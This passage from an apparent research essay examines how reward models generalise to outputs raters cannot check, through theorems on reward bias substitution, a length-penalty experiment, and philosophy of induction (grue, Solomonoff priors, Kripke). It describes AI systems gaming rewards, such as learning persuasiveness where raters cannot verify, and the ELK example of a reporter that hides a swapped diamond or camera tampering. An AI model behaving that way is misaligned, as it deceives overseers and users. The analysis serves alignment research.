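The researchers classify a correction by comparing the policy trained on the original reward with the policy trained on the corrected one. They check whether the average intended reward changed and whether any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if the intended reward doesn't depend on it, on average, once the prompt and the other features are fixed.

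| Intended reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

"Reward bias substitution" covers the last two cells on the right. The policy switches from one way of scoring highly to another, with no gain in what the designers wanted.

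### Why audit scores cannot identify the outcome

The paper's main theorem is that no score computed on the audit distribution can distinguish a successful correction from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the intended reward of every audited response.

The proof uses four cases that look identical in the audit. Let the intended reward be accuracy, and let the learned reward be length + confidence + accuracy, with each feature in standard units. The features are uncorrelated in the audit data, so correcting for length leaves confidence + accuracy. Four developers each use this reward model with a different reference policy. The policies differ only in which features tend to occur together in their outputs.

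With normally distributed features, optimization under a KL penalty raises a feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Taking length out of the reward therefore changes average confidence by minus the correlation between length and confidence, divided by β, and it changes average accuracy in the same way. With β at 1:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
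|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four developers audit the same responses with the same two reward functions and the same intended reward, so every accuracy figure, win rate or correlation they compute is the same. (The published proof uses +0.5 where the first column has −0.5, and confidence then falls. The definition counts a change in either direction, which makes "substitution" a rather broad label.)

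The theorem shows only that a test that leaves out the policy can't predict what the policy will write. This problem differs from grue-like ambiguity, because all four cases share the same intended reward and the same learned reward. A developer would face it even if they knew the intended reward of every audited response.

If the audited responses come from the reference policy, a developer who knows β can partly get around this problem by weighting each response by e^(r̂/β) to estimate what the optimized policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely produces, which is the risk described in the regret theorems.

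The researchers also prove that accuracy and win rates do not depend on the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as doubling the KL penalty. A correction usually changes the spread of scores, so part of its effect on the policy may be unrelated to the feature it targets.

### A length penalty that made answers worse

To look for substitution in practice, the group trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four policies at each value for 600 steps.

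| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple-choice questions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, open questions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

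The penalty worked as intended on length, but at λ = 8 the policy got many more open trivia questions wrong while stating slightly more confidence in its answers. A developer who checked only length and the multiple-choice test MMLU would have missed this harm. Training without the penalty did not cause these changes, so the penalty was responsible. The changes were statistically significant, although four training runs leave a wide range for accuracy on open questions, from 0.29 to 0.52. The policy's tendency to abandon an answer when a user objected did not change significantly.

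*Reward Bias Substitution* interprets the result as harmful substitution, from length to confidence. Reward models tend to penalize hedging, and a length penalty further encourages the policy to drop it. The figures are stronger evidence of the harm than of this explanation. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but lost accuracy accounts for 0.15 of the increase and added confidence for only 0.04. The researchers did not test whether the reward model was rewarding confidence in these outputs or whether the policy refused more questions. They used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

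### Published corrections under best-of-n selection

The group then tested two published methods for removing length bias on five reward models. One, published by Zeyu Huang and colleagues in 2025, fits a curve that predicts score from length, then subtracts the prediction from the score. The method appeared to work on prompts from AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, where it cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

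That figure pools responses to different prompts, but best-of-n selection compares responses to the same prompt. Demanding prompts may get longer answers and higher scores, so score and length can rise together across prompts even if length has no effect on the score within each one. In that case, subtracting the overall trend penalizes longer answers. Within prompts, the average correlation between score and length rose slightly in absolute value, from 0.103 to 0.116. For the smallest Skywork model, it went from 0.088 to −0.228. On school mathematics, the accuracy of the answers selected by AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent.

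The second method, from Fein and colleagues' *One Bias After Another*, finds a direction in the reward model's internal representation that distinguishes long from short responses to the same prompt, and removes it. It brought the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval closer to zero for all five reward models and improved the selected answers for four. For the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, the answers selected after correction beat those selected without it only 46.2 per cent of the time. Three of the five researchers behind this comparison had helped design the second method, and the team ran the first method at a standard setting without tuning it for each model. Still, the comparison shows that a correction can work when its designers measure the bias among responses to the same prompt, since those are the responses that selection compares.

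### Thirty published methods

The researchers also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. In five, the intended reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the researchers' own new tests. Another twelve reported that the trained or selected outputs improved, but didn't report how a stated list of other features changed. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the effect on the intended reward.

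None of the 30 therefore showed that a correction had succeeded, and none measured confidence in the policy's outputs. Many of the methods may well work, but their published results don't rule out substitution.

### Testing on the optimized policy

The theory's positive result is that developers can identify the outcome of a correction by comparing outputs from the policies trained before and after it. They need the change in average intended reward and the change in each spurious feature on their list. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, since these changes define the outcomes, but developers can use it to decide what to measure.

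The paper recommends testing the corrected reward model with best-of-n selection or a short reinforcement learning run, using at least two reference policies from different model families. It advises developers to track at least length, confidence and flattery, record the spread of scores, and estimate the intended reward with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria. These tests are still needed when several features are corrected at once, because a joint correction that looks perfect on the audit data can still fail on the policy's outputs.

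If the intended reward falls, developers can repeat the test with only part of the correction, such as a quarter or half. If some partial correction does better than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If no partial correction helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality and should not have been removed.

A correction that passes these tests has not made the policy switch to another feature that the developers measured, but the policy may have switched to one they did not measure.

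### Where raters are needed

Most of these methods require someone to list the rival hypotheses by choosing which features to set against quality in test pairs, which rules to use for stripping responses, or which features to track in a policy's outputs. The multi-headed network and the repeated labelling of policy outputs can find rivals that nobody listed, but they need correct labels on the new cases.

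Those labels may not be available. A network with two heads might learn both the rule that scores accuracy throughout and the rival that scores accuracy where raters can check it and persuasiveness where they can't. It might also correctly identify the uncheckable responses as the ones where the two disagree. But if persuasive errors leave raters right only 40 per cent of the time on such pairs, the majority of 19 labels selects the wrong head 81 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 labels does so 98 per cent of the time. Repeatedly labelling the policy's outputs fails in the same way, because each round adds more evidence for persuasiveness.

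Test pairs also have this difficulty, because to make two responses that differ in accuracy but are equally persuasive, someone must know which one is accurate. The length penalty's damage was detected because the trivia questions had known answers.

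## Whether training has a principled counterpart to projectibility

When nobody can label an output correctly, its score depends on the inductive bias of the reward model's training. Experiments can reveal which rule a network projects to such outputs. Whether projecting that rule is justified is a separate question, and so is whether designers can know either answer in advance. Similarly, in Goodman's riddle, everyone agrees that people project "green", and the puzzle is what justifies doing so.

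### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about reward models can argue in four steps:

1. Labelled comparisons don't favour any one of the rules that fit them equally well.
2. A learner that settles on one of these rules must rank them on some other basis, which is its inductive bias.
3. Any such ranking depends on a language or representation, and a different language can reverse it.
4. The comparisons don't favour one language over another.

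It follows that no ranking of the fitting rules is better than any other unless someone supplies a further ground.

A learner that averages over all the fitting rules instead of choosing one still needs the second step, because the weights in the average also rank the rules. If the weights are equal, every new pair of responses is tied.

Scorzato's *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* supports the third step by combining all the laws of a theory, however many, into one quantity Ξ that equals zero exactly when they all hold. The whole theory then becomes a single short law, Ξ = 0. In the same way, one invented word for "accurate where raters can check, persuasive elsewhere" makes that reward hypothesis as short as "prefer accuracy".

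The argument doesn't make a network's behaviour arbitrary. Each network has a specific architecture and starting weights, so there is a fact about how it will extrapolate, and a good enough theory could predict it. The sceptic denies only that this fact is a reason to trust the extrapolation.

The conclusion also allows for further grounds. Philosophers have proposed several, and training has a counterpart to each. These counterparts help explain what networks learn and sometimes help designers predict it, but none is enough to single out the intended reward.

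### What statistical learning theory settles

Some machine learning researchers think that statistical learning theory has already dissolved the riddle. Their best evidence is a theorem about learning that is "probably approximately correct", an idea that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Let H be a finite set of rules, one of which is right, and draw m cases at random. If

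m ≥ (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that fits all m cases errs on at most a share ε of new cases from the same source. Suppose H contains 2^100 rules, and ε and δ are both 0.01. About 7,400 comparisons are then enough, if raters make no mistakes.

When H is infinite, its VC dimension replaces its size. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the rules in H can label in every possible combination. Aaronson's example in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* is the set of rules that label points "yes" inside some interval on a line and "no" outside it. These rules can label two points in all four ways. With three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. If the VC dimension is infinite, no finite number of cases is enough for every source.

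This guarantee answers the worry that a rule has fitted the data by luck, but it doesn't solve the grue problem, because it covers every fitting rule in H, including gated rivals. Suppose H contains only the intended reward and one gated rival. Its VC dimension is 1, the lowest possible for a set with more than one rule, yet the theorem gives no reason to prefer either rule.

Aaronson considers the theorem's most serious drawback to be its assumption that training and test examples come from the same source. The assumption suits a student who crams for an exam with last year's questions, but not a physicist who predicts something different in kind from anything yet observed. Aaronson knows of no good mathematical model of the physicist's kind of learning. *Model Successor Functions* (Chang and Bisk, 2025) describes a growing interest in learners that train on easy cases and then face harder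 ones, where they must infer from finite data a principle that applies without limit. A reward model is in this position when raters can judge only the easier responses.

### Simplicity

The most exact appeal to simplicity is a prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It gives each hypothesis a weight of roughly 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If the intended reward takes 500 bits and a gated rival takes 520, the rival starts at odds of one to 2^20, or about one to a million. The labelled comparisons don't change these odds, because both hypotheses fit them equally well. In training, the measured simplicity bias of neural networks corresponds to this prior, and the architecture and pretrained weights correspond to the programming language.

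The sceptic will ask which programming language. A theorem limits how much the answer matters. For any two general-purpose languages P and Q there is a constant c such that

|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c for every x,

where K is the length of the shortest program for x in each language. The constant is the number of bits needed to write an interpreter for one language in the other, and it can easily exceed 20. Suppose Q has a short built-in name for the gated rule and has to build the intended reward by undoing the gate. In Q the rival might take 500 bits and the intended reward 520. Each length has moved by only 20 bits, as the theorem allows, and the odds are now a million to one in the rival's favour.

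*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a post on an online forum, asks whether this free choice of language makes complexity subjective. The usual reply is that the choice stops mattering as data accumulate, because predictions from different Solomonoff priors converge. But they converge on the sequence the learner goes on observing, and no labelled comparison counts against a grue-like hypothesis. *Law without law* has a similar limitation, since its answer to the test that flips after N bits holds only in the limit of ever longer strings. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents the approach as an attempt to satisfy two reasonable requirements about what a universal predictor can compute. The attempt fails, by an extension of an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Sterkenburg also scrutinizes the claims that the approach provides a foundation for Occam's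 razor and an ideal for machine learning.

Aaronson thinks grue matters less than it seems to. A language with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words might make hypotheses ten times as long. If its speakers can define "green" once and reuse the definition, it adds only a fixed number of bits. Neither increase affects whether the length of hypotheses grows polynomially or exponentially with the size of the learning problem. Aaronson therefore calls grue a "small-n effect", which matters less as learning problems become more complicated.

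That is a good reason to ignore grue when the question is whether a whole class of rules is learnable. It doesn't help us choose between two rules that fit equally well, because their odds depend on the difference in their lengths, however long the rules are. A 20-bit difference is 4 per cent of a 500-bit rule and 0.002 per cent of a million-bit rule, but the odds are about a million to one in both cases.

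Aaronson makes an exception for languages that differ in expressive power, which is more useful to designers. Someone who had never heard of differential equations would need a huge table of precomputed solutions to express Newton's mechanics, so it would look no simpler to them than Ptolemy's epicycles. A reward model that reads only the prompt and the response has a similar limitation. To reward genuine quotations, it would have to store them, whereas it can compute whether something reads like a genuine quotation. If designers give it a search tool, it can look quotations up instead of storing them, and the intended rule becomes the shorter one.

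A short description doesn't guarantee that a learner can find the rule, either. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key of perhaps 128 bits to produce outputs that no efficient procedure can distinguish from random ones. Its description is little longer than the key, so a prior based on program length ranks it highly. But a learner that could predict its outputs from examples could use those predictions to distinguish them from random ones, so if such functions exist, no efficient training procedure can learn them from examples.

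Even in an agreed language, the simplest rule that fits the data may be wrong, as it was for the robot whose learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved behind the person's head. The post *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that the simplicity bias which makes "acting smart" generalize doesn't favour "acting aligned with human values" to the same extent. A plausible reason is that short physical laws work remarkably well, which gives a learner that prefers short rules an advantage in predicting the physical world. Nobody has shown that similarly short rules can capture what people want from an essay or a piece of advice. Aaronson similarly suspects that the real puzzle about grue concerns the world, because green fits the world's structure better than grue does, and he doubts that analyzing language could solve it.

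### Entrenchment

Pretraining has an obvious counterpart to entrenchment, Goodman's ground for projectibility. Human text records an enormous number of past projections, in diagnoses, forecasts, reviews and marks on essays. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes a language model as an aggregate of vastly many probabilistic laws, each relating the beginning of a text to its continuation. Predicates that people use in predictions affect many of these laws, while "grue" affects hardly any outside philosophy. The reward model inherits this record from the base model, and the record's influence can persist through training on tens of thousands of comparisons. Designers can inspect some of that influence in advance by reading the base model's probabilities.

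Entrenchment provides some justification as well as an explanation. *Conceptual Spaces* (Scholz, 2024) argues that some predicates stayed in use because past projections using them succeeded, and that this success is a weak reason to keep using them.

The problem for a reward model is that writing can succeed without being accurate. A predicate's survival in medicine depends partly on whether patients recover or die, but a way of writing survives because readers like it, buy it or repeat it. Confident forecasts and flattering letters have succeeded in this sense for centuries, whether or not they were true. The corpus therefore entrenches what readers approve of along with what is accurate, and it is least useful where readers couldn't tell the two apart.

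Past projections can also produce their own confirmation. Deng and Varzi mention police forces that use arrest records to predict where crimes will happen and decide where to send officers. More officers in a district tend to make more arrests there, and those arrests are then recorded as evidence that the prediction was right. Reward models could affect text in the same way. If they give lists higher scores, policies write more lists, some of those lists end up on the web, and the next base model is trained on a corpus in which lists are more entrenched.

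Scorzato doubts that anyone can measure entrenchment, and asks whether an experiment repeated at home thousands of times a day counts as much as one that CERN, the particle physics laboratory, spent twenty years preparing. Pretraining handles this crudely, since its loss weights every word equally unless developers reweight the corpus. A claim in a thousand forum posts therefore outweighs a careful correction that appeared once. Scorzato adds that entrenchment favors the wrong theory even in clear cases, since an old theory with many ad hoc repairs has a longer record than a simple and accurate new one.

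### Natural kinds and the geometry of representations

Hatef (2024), in *Projectibility and Science*, points out that a predicate can be entrenched in something other than language. For Quine, it is entrenched in human cognition, which has an evolved sense of similarity. Two green emeralds are more alike than two grue emeralds if only one of the grue ones is green. For David Lewis, natural properties belong to the structure of the world, and we find out which properties are natural through physics. Lewis rejected the idea that a property could become natural because human minds use it.

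The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that people represent objects as points in a conceptual space, where distance measures dissimilarity. The dimensions of colour space, for example, are hue, saturation and brightness. In his theory, a natural property must be a convex region, meaning that anything between two points in the region is also in it. Green is a convex region of colour space. If time is added as a dimension, grue occupies the green part before t and the blue part afterwards, so its region is not convex. Convexity is only a necessary condition, because "not black" is also convex but hardly seems natural.

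A reward model's hidden representations also place responses in a space, so the test carries over. In a simpler space with only two dimensions, length and accuracy, suppose a gated rival scores a response by its accuracy up to 2,000 words and by minus its accuracy beyond that. A 1,000-word response with an accuracy of 8 and a 3,000-word response with an accuracy of −8 both score 8. The response halfway between them, with 2,000 words and an accuracy of 0, scores 0, so the high-scoring region isn't convex and the test correctly rejects the rule.

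But "longer than 2,000 words" is convex. So is the set of spoon positions that score above any given threshold under the robot's mistaken reward, because it contains every position behind a certain point. Requiring convexity therefore rules out arbitrary switches but still allows the kinds of error that reward models are known to make.

In the network's own representation space, convexity doesn't exclude any rule. An explicit reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, so the responses that score above any threshold lie on one side of a flat boundary, and such a region is always convex. A network that had learned the gated rule would have arranged its representations so that this rule also had a flat boundary.

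Gärdenfors saw a version of this problem, since anyone can choose a conceptual space in which their favourite properties count as natural. He replied that people don't choose their conceptual spaces freely, because these develop through interaction with reality. A language model interacts mostly with text, and the same doubt arises about what succeeds there.

Scholz argues that this reply can't justify induction even for people, because evolution also favours useful mistakes. Mistaking a boulder for a bear, for example, does a hiker less harm than the reverse. In Scholz's view, the success of our concepts makes sense only if they capture real structure in the world, so naturalness needs a component like Lewis's as well as a cognitive one. That may work for emeralds and electrons, but it is much less clear that "a helpful answer" marks a division in nature that any science could discover.

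Scorzato keeps convexity but applies it only to direct measurements. A single thermometer reading can be 20 ± 1 degrees, but not "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". If someone measures the colour of a newly found emerald close to t, with a slightly inaccurate clock, the result in ordinary terms is a single region, roughly green at roughly t, but in Goodman's terms it splits into "grue, just before t" and "bleen, just after t". A device that reported grue directly, without a split, would have to be less accurate or detect some additional quantity, and a theory that assumes an additional quantity is longer.

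Scorzato then defines the complexity of a theory as the length of its shortest formulation, counting only formulations that are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. In general, Ξ = 0 no longer qualifies, since nobody can measure Ξ directly with that precision. Scientists discard the more complex of two equally accurate theories.

This is the best available repair of simplicity, because it ties the choice of language to something other than taste. However, it seems to favour the wrong rule when applied to labelled comparisons. The direct measurements there are raters' choices and countable features such as length, and they don't include accuracy beyond the raters' competence. The theory that raters choose what looks right to them predicts the labels at least as well as the theory that they choose what is accurate, and it needs no unmeasured quantity.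 Designers would have to add a measurement, for instance by running the code or looking up the facts, before the criterion could favour accuracy. Scorzato also offers the criterion as a description of how scientists choose theories, and doesn't claim that the chosen theories are more likely to hold in future.

### Features that people do not recognize

There is some evidence that networks and primates share a sense of similarity. According to Buckner, neuroscientists who compared image networks with recordings from monkeys' visual cortex found the same kinds of features at comparable depths of processing in both. If networks always projected the features that people find natural, designers could use their own sense of similarity to predict how a network would extrapolate.

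Buckner doubts this because of the predictive features that people can't see. These features aren't mere noise, but Buckner warns that they may be artifacts rather than real properties of the objects. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, is useful evidence about where the light was, but it is partly a product of the lens. Buckner also used to cycle through a German forest where sunlight flickering between the trees reliably set off a visual migraine, whose shimmering pattern predicted the forest perfectly but wasn't part of it.

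A feature isn't necessarily an artifact just because people don't recognize it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most humans, and these contrasts may matter a great deal in a mating display. Whether a feature is an artifact also depends on its purpose. J. J. Abrams wanted the lens flares in his first *Star Trek* film, so they aren't defects there.

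Buckner suggests several ways to tell the difference. One is to work out which architectural choices produce which features. Another is to check whether very different methods find the same feature, although reward models and judges often share errors. The most decisive is intervention. For a reward model, an experimenter could rewrite responses to add a feature that the model rewards and see whether the responses become more useful.

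That test needs an independent way of telling whether a response is more useful. Buckner's main scientific example, protein folding, has one. On its first entry in a protein-folding competition, DeepMind's AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins, perhaps by using features too complex for people to grasp. Laboratories could measure the shapes of those proteins, so researchers could check AlphaFold's predictions without understanding the features. When a reward model scores an essay on a disputed question, it might be detecting real merit that no reader can see, or it might be responding to an artifact of its own processing, and no laboratory measurement can show which.

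### Causal structure

Another reason to prefer green is that people know something about why emeralds are green. *The Problem Of Grue Isn't* (2015) argues that grue looks troubling only because it distorts our understanding of what causes the colour. Nothing in the nature of an emerald changes on Goodman's chosen date. But if "grue" combined green with red and its date fell at the right time in autumn, the grue-like prediction about a leaf would come true. Mentioning a time therefore doesn't disqualify a predicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example of events within 30 milliseconds of the big bang, which appear in good cosmological hypotheses.

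The counterpart in training is to look for relations that stay the same across environments, such as different sources of comparisons. Suppose raters always choose the better response, and the better response is also the longer one in 95 per cent of comparisons from one source but only 60 per cent from another. The rule "the better response wins" is always right in both sources, while the accuracy of "the longer response wins" changes between them. A learner that accepts only stable relations will reject the length rule, but it can do so only because the sources differ. If the better response were longer 95 per cent of the time in both, the length rule would look stable too.

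This method looks for the causes of the labels, which may not include what the designers care about. The immediate cause of every label is a rater's impression of the two responses. Suppose the more accurate response wins 95 per cent of comparisons in school mathematics, where raters can check the answers, and 55 per cent in legal advice, where they mostly can't. Suppose also that the response that looks more accurate to the rater wins 95 per cent of the time in both. An invariance test then correctly identifies apparent accuracy as a cause of the labels and rejects actual accuracy as an unstable correlate.

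Comparisons alone can therefore identify, at best, what raters respond to. To infer the intended reward, designers need causal knowledge from elsewhere, such as the knowledge that padding an answer can't make it true. They often have such knowledge, which lets them predict that a correlation between length and quality will break once a policy starts to pad. They know much less about what makes a long legal argument or a research plan good, so it is harder to predict which correlations will break there.

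### A record of success

All these grounds are meant to explain why a bias is a good one. Reliabilists, such as the philosopher Alvin Goldman, think requiring such an explanation is too demanding. They hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain why it does. By this standard, a network's projections are justified if its bias reliably leads it to the intended reward, even if nobody can defend the bias. Designers would still have to find out whether their network had such a bias.

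A formal version of the idea appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002, substantially revised June 2026). It compares two rules for predicting the colour of emeralds, assuming that either all emeralds are green or all are grue for some unknown switching time. The natural rule projects green until a blue emerald turns up. If all emeralds are green, this rule is right from the start. If they are grue, a blue emerald eventually reveals the switching time, and the rule settles on the truth. The "gruesome" rule always projects the next grue predicate that fits the evidence. If all emeralds are green, it keeps predicting a switch and never settles on the truth.

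The natural rule therefore succeeds in every case, unlike the gruesome rule. Speakers of a grue language would have to agree, since the argument doesn't depend on vocabulary or treat either hypothesis as less plausible beforehand. This argument is the cleanest answer to the third step of the sceptical argument, but it depends on which possibilities are open. With a different set, the same analysis can recommend projecting grue.

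It also depends on someone eventually observing a blue emerald after t. The natural rule may be wrong for a long time, and it recovers only because of that observation. Developers supply the equivalent observation when they label a policy's outputs and retrain the reward model, provided that raters judge those outputs correctly. When nobody can judge the outputs, that observation never comes, so the rule cannot correct itself.

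Without that guarantee, designers might rely on the bias's past record. Suppose a training method with this bias has extrapolated correctly in all 1,000 cases that designers checked. That record supports "this method extrapolates correctly" and "this method extrapolates correctly where someone can check" equally well, because both hypotheses predict all 1,000 successes. To prefer the first, designers need a further bias about how biases extrapolate, and the sceptical argument applies to that bias too.

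Hatef discusses a similar circle in the appeal to science. Science is supposed to find out which predicates are fit for induction, but science itself uses induction. One reply is that a small sample is enough when all members of a kind are alike in the relevant respect. Erwin Chargaff, for example, drew his rules about the composition of all DNA from only nine types of organism. Hatef concludes that this reply doesn't break the circle, because it assumes that we already know which things form a uniform kind. Hatef looks instead to philosophical arguments for the reality of scientific kinds, and concedes that these arguments must not rest on induction. For reward models, the reply would have to assume that checkable and uncheckable responses form a single kind as far as a network's extrapolation is concerned, which is what is in doubt.

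Designers can learn more from a record than the sceptic suggests if they choose the checks well. They can train a reward model only on easy problems and test it on hard ones with known answers, or train it in one language or subject and test it in another. Each test crosses a boundary at which a gated rival could have switched. If a method crosses 20 randomly chosen boundaries without failing, designers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails at fewer than 14 per cent of such boundaries.

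Every boundary in the collection has known answers on its far side, so the boundary between checkable and uncheckable responses isn't a random draw from that collection. A test on hard problems can expose a reward model that has learned what convinces ordinary raters, but not one that has learned what convinces the experts who wrote the answer key.

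## What would make a reward correct on outputs nobody can check

After t, someone can test whether Goodman's emeralds are green or grue by digging one up and looking at it. But when no rater can judge a response, there may never be a comparable test to decide between two reward hypotheses that rank it differently. It is disputed whether any fact makes one of them correct, and the answer may vary from one response to another.

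Suppose a policy writes a schedule for a national power grid that no engineer can understand. The operators run it, and the power either stays on through the next winter or fails. This is close to Goodman's case, except that the operators can run only one schedule at a time. Nobody sees how the rejected schedule would have done, so the result tests only half of the reward model's comparison.

Suppose the policy writes a proof of ten million steps in ordinary mathematical prose. Whether every step follows from earlier ones is a matter of fact, so the reward can be right or wrong about it. But at a minute per step, a rater would need 19 years of nonstop reading to get through the proof. If someone translates it into a formal language, a program can check it, which makes the proof more like the power schedule.

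Finally, suppose the policy proposes two plans for educating people who will live for 500 years. One gives them a century of general study, and the other trains them for a job by the age of 20. Raters have approved of both breadth and early independence, but only in plans for lives of about 80 years. Their past approval doesn't determine whether a century of study is worth delaying independence that long. Later observation might not settle the question either, since people who grew up under each plan might prefer their own.

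### Plus and quus

The education example resembles a problem that the philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1982, in a book about Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it with addition. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person had always meant "quus", where x quus y is x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Every sum they have done fits both functions, but if they meant quus, the answer that fits their past meaning is 5. Recalling a rule, such as combining two heaps of marbles and counting the result, doesn't help, because they have counted only finitely many heaps and "count" could have a similar hidden exception. The sceptic grants them perfect memory and full knowledge of their own mind and behaviour, and still asks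 what fact made "plus" mean addition rather than quus.

*On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'* (1993) explains that Kripke noticed his problem's similarity to grue and stated the difference. Goodman's problem is about which prediction the evidence supports. He asks why we shouldn't predict that grass, which has been grue so far, will stay grue. Kripke's problem is about what someone meant. He asks how we know that we didn't mean grue by "green" all along, in which case we should now call the sky green and not the grass.

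Reward modeling raises both problems, and solving one doesn't solve the other. Even if a developer could predict every choice raters will make, a rater might still choose the proof that is worse by the standard they meant to apply. The developer could also know for certain that raters meant "more accurate" by "better" without knowing which of two proofs is more accurate.

Some philosophers nonetheless think the two problems are fundamentally the same. Dorst's *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (2014) argues that Goodman's problem is a special case of Kripke's. In both, there is more than one way to continue a finite record that fits the instruction to "go on in the same way". Goodman's solution relies on how often people have projected "green". To count those uses, we must already know that the speakers didn't mean grue, but everything they correctly called green before t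 was also grue. Sahu's *Is New Riddle of Induction a Form of Rule-Following Skepticism?* reaches a similar conclusion but concedes that Goodman might have rejected it.

Dorst's argument depends on Goodman's claim that no feature distinguishes green from grue, but Dorst leaves open whether the claim is true. Someone who rejects it can take the meanings of words for granted and still ask Goodman's question about evidence.

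In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models, with the training data in place of the person's past sums. The models they tested added almost perfectly up to the longest numbers in their training data but failed on longer ones. Researchers could recognize this failure because they knew the right sums. To recognize a similar failure in the score of an unchecked response, we first need an account of what the right score would be.

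### Approval as a guide to the facts

The simplest account is that raters were trying to judge something that doesn't depend on them, such as truth. If so, a rater who approves a false answer is wrong by their own standard, and the ten-million-step proof has a correct score even if nobody ever learns it.

A network trained on raters' answers could learn to predict what raters would say instead of what is true. The clearest example is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A prediction model predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and the system picks a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and a few of them replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The prediction model must represent the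 tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict the video correctly. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening. They train it only on simple cases, where people know the answers.

Two very different reporters fit this training equally well:

- The direct translator converts what the prediction model represents into human terms and reports it.
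- The human simulator works out what a person who saw the video and the plan would believe, and reports that.

The translator and the simulator both answer every training question correctly, so they have the same loss. But when a complicated plan swaps the diamond for a perfect copy, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. The translator corresponds to the earlier rule that scored accuracy everywhere, and the simulator to the one that scored persuasiveness where raters can't check.

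Better reasoning by the simulated person doesn't remove the difference. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* defines an idealized human's answer as the result of applying Bayes' rule to the observations. Suppose this person initially gives a fake diamond a probability of one in 1,000, and fakes look exactly like real diamonds on camera. After watching a video of a fake, the person will still be 99.9 per cent sure that the diamond is real. The reasoning is correct, but the observations don't contain the information needed to identify the fake.

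Developers can try to steer training towards the translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are more sensitive to the prediction model's internal state, since an ordinary simulator gives the same answer for a diamond and a perfect fake. But a simulator could use that internal state as a source of random numbers, pick one of the situations that fit the video, and answer as if that situation were real. Its answers would then vary with the internal state without revealing whether the diamond was there.

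The same ambiguity is an objection to the account itself. The account says that raters' approval tracked truth, but "looks true to a careful person" fits every approval they have given. David Lewis replied to Kripke that adding is a more natural thing to mean than quadding, but this only counts against rules with arbitrary exceptions, and "looks true" has none. What people do when they discover a mistake is better evidence that they meant truth. Someone who learns that the diamond is a fake withdraws their approval, which would make little sense if they had only wanted a convincing video. A sceptic can reply that people have discovered only finitely many mistakes. That matters if we want to prove what raters meant, but it is no particular reason to think they meant appearance. More practically, the account can't rank the two education plans unless there is some independent fact about which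 is better.

### Correcting for what raters believed

If raters value the right things but misjudge what they see, a learner could in principle correct for their mistakes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when this is possible. They describe each output by the strengths of its features and assume that each feature has a fixed reward. Raters use the same rewards but apply them to the features they believe are present:

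- true value = sum of (actual strength × reward)
- rater's feedback = sum of (believed strength × reward)

The learner knows the feedback and both sets of strengths, and has to find the rewards.

In one of their examples, the reward for computer code depends on four features: vulnerabilities (−5), syntax errors (−2), simplicity (1) and validity (3). The rater judges five blocks of code and makes one mistake, missing a vulnerability in block D.

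| Block | What the rater believes is present | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A | Syntax error 1, validity 1 | 1 |
| B | Simplicity 1, validity 1 | 4 |
| C | Syntax error 3, validity 2 | 0 |
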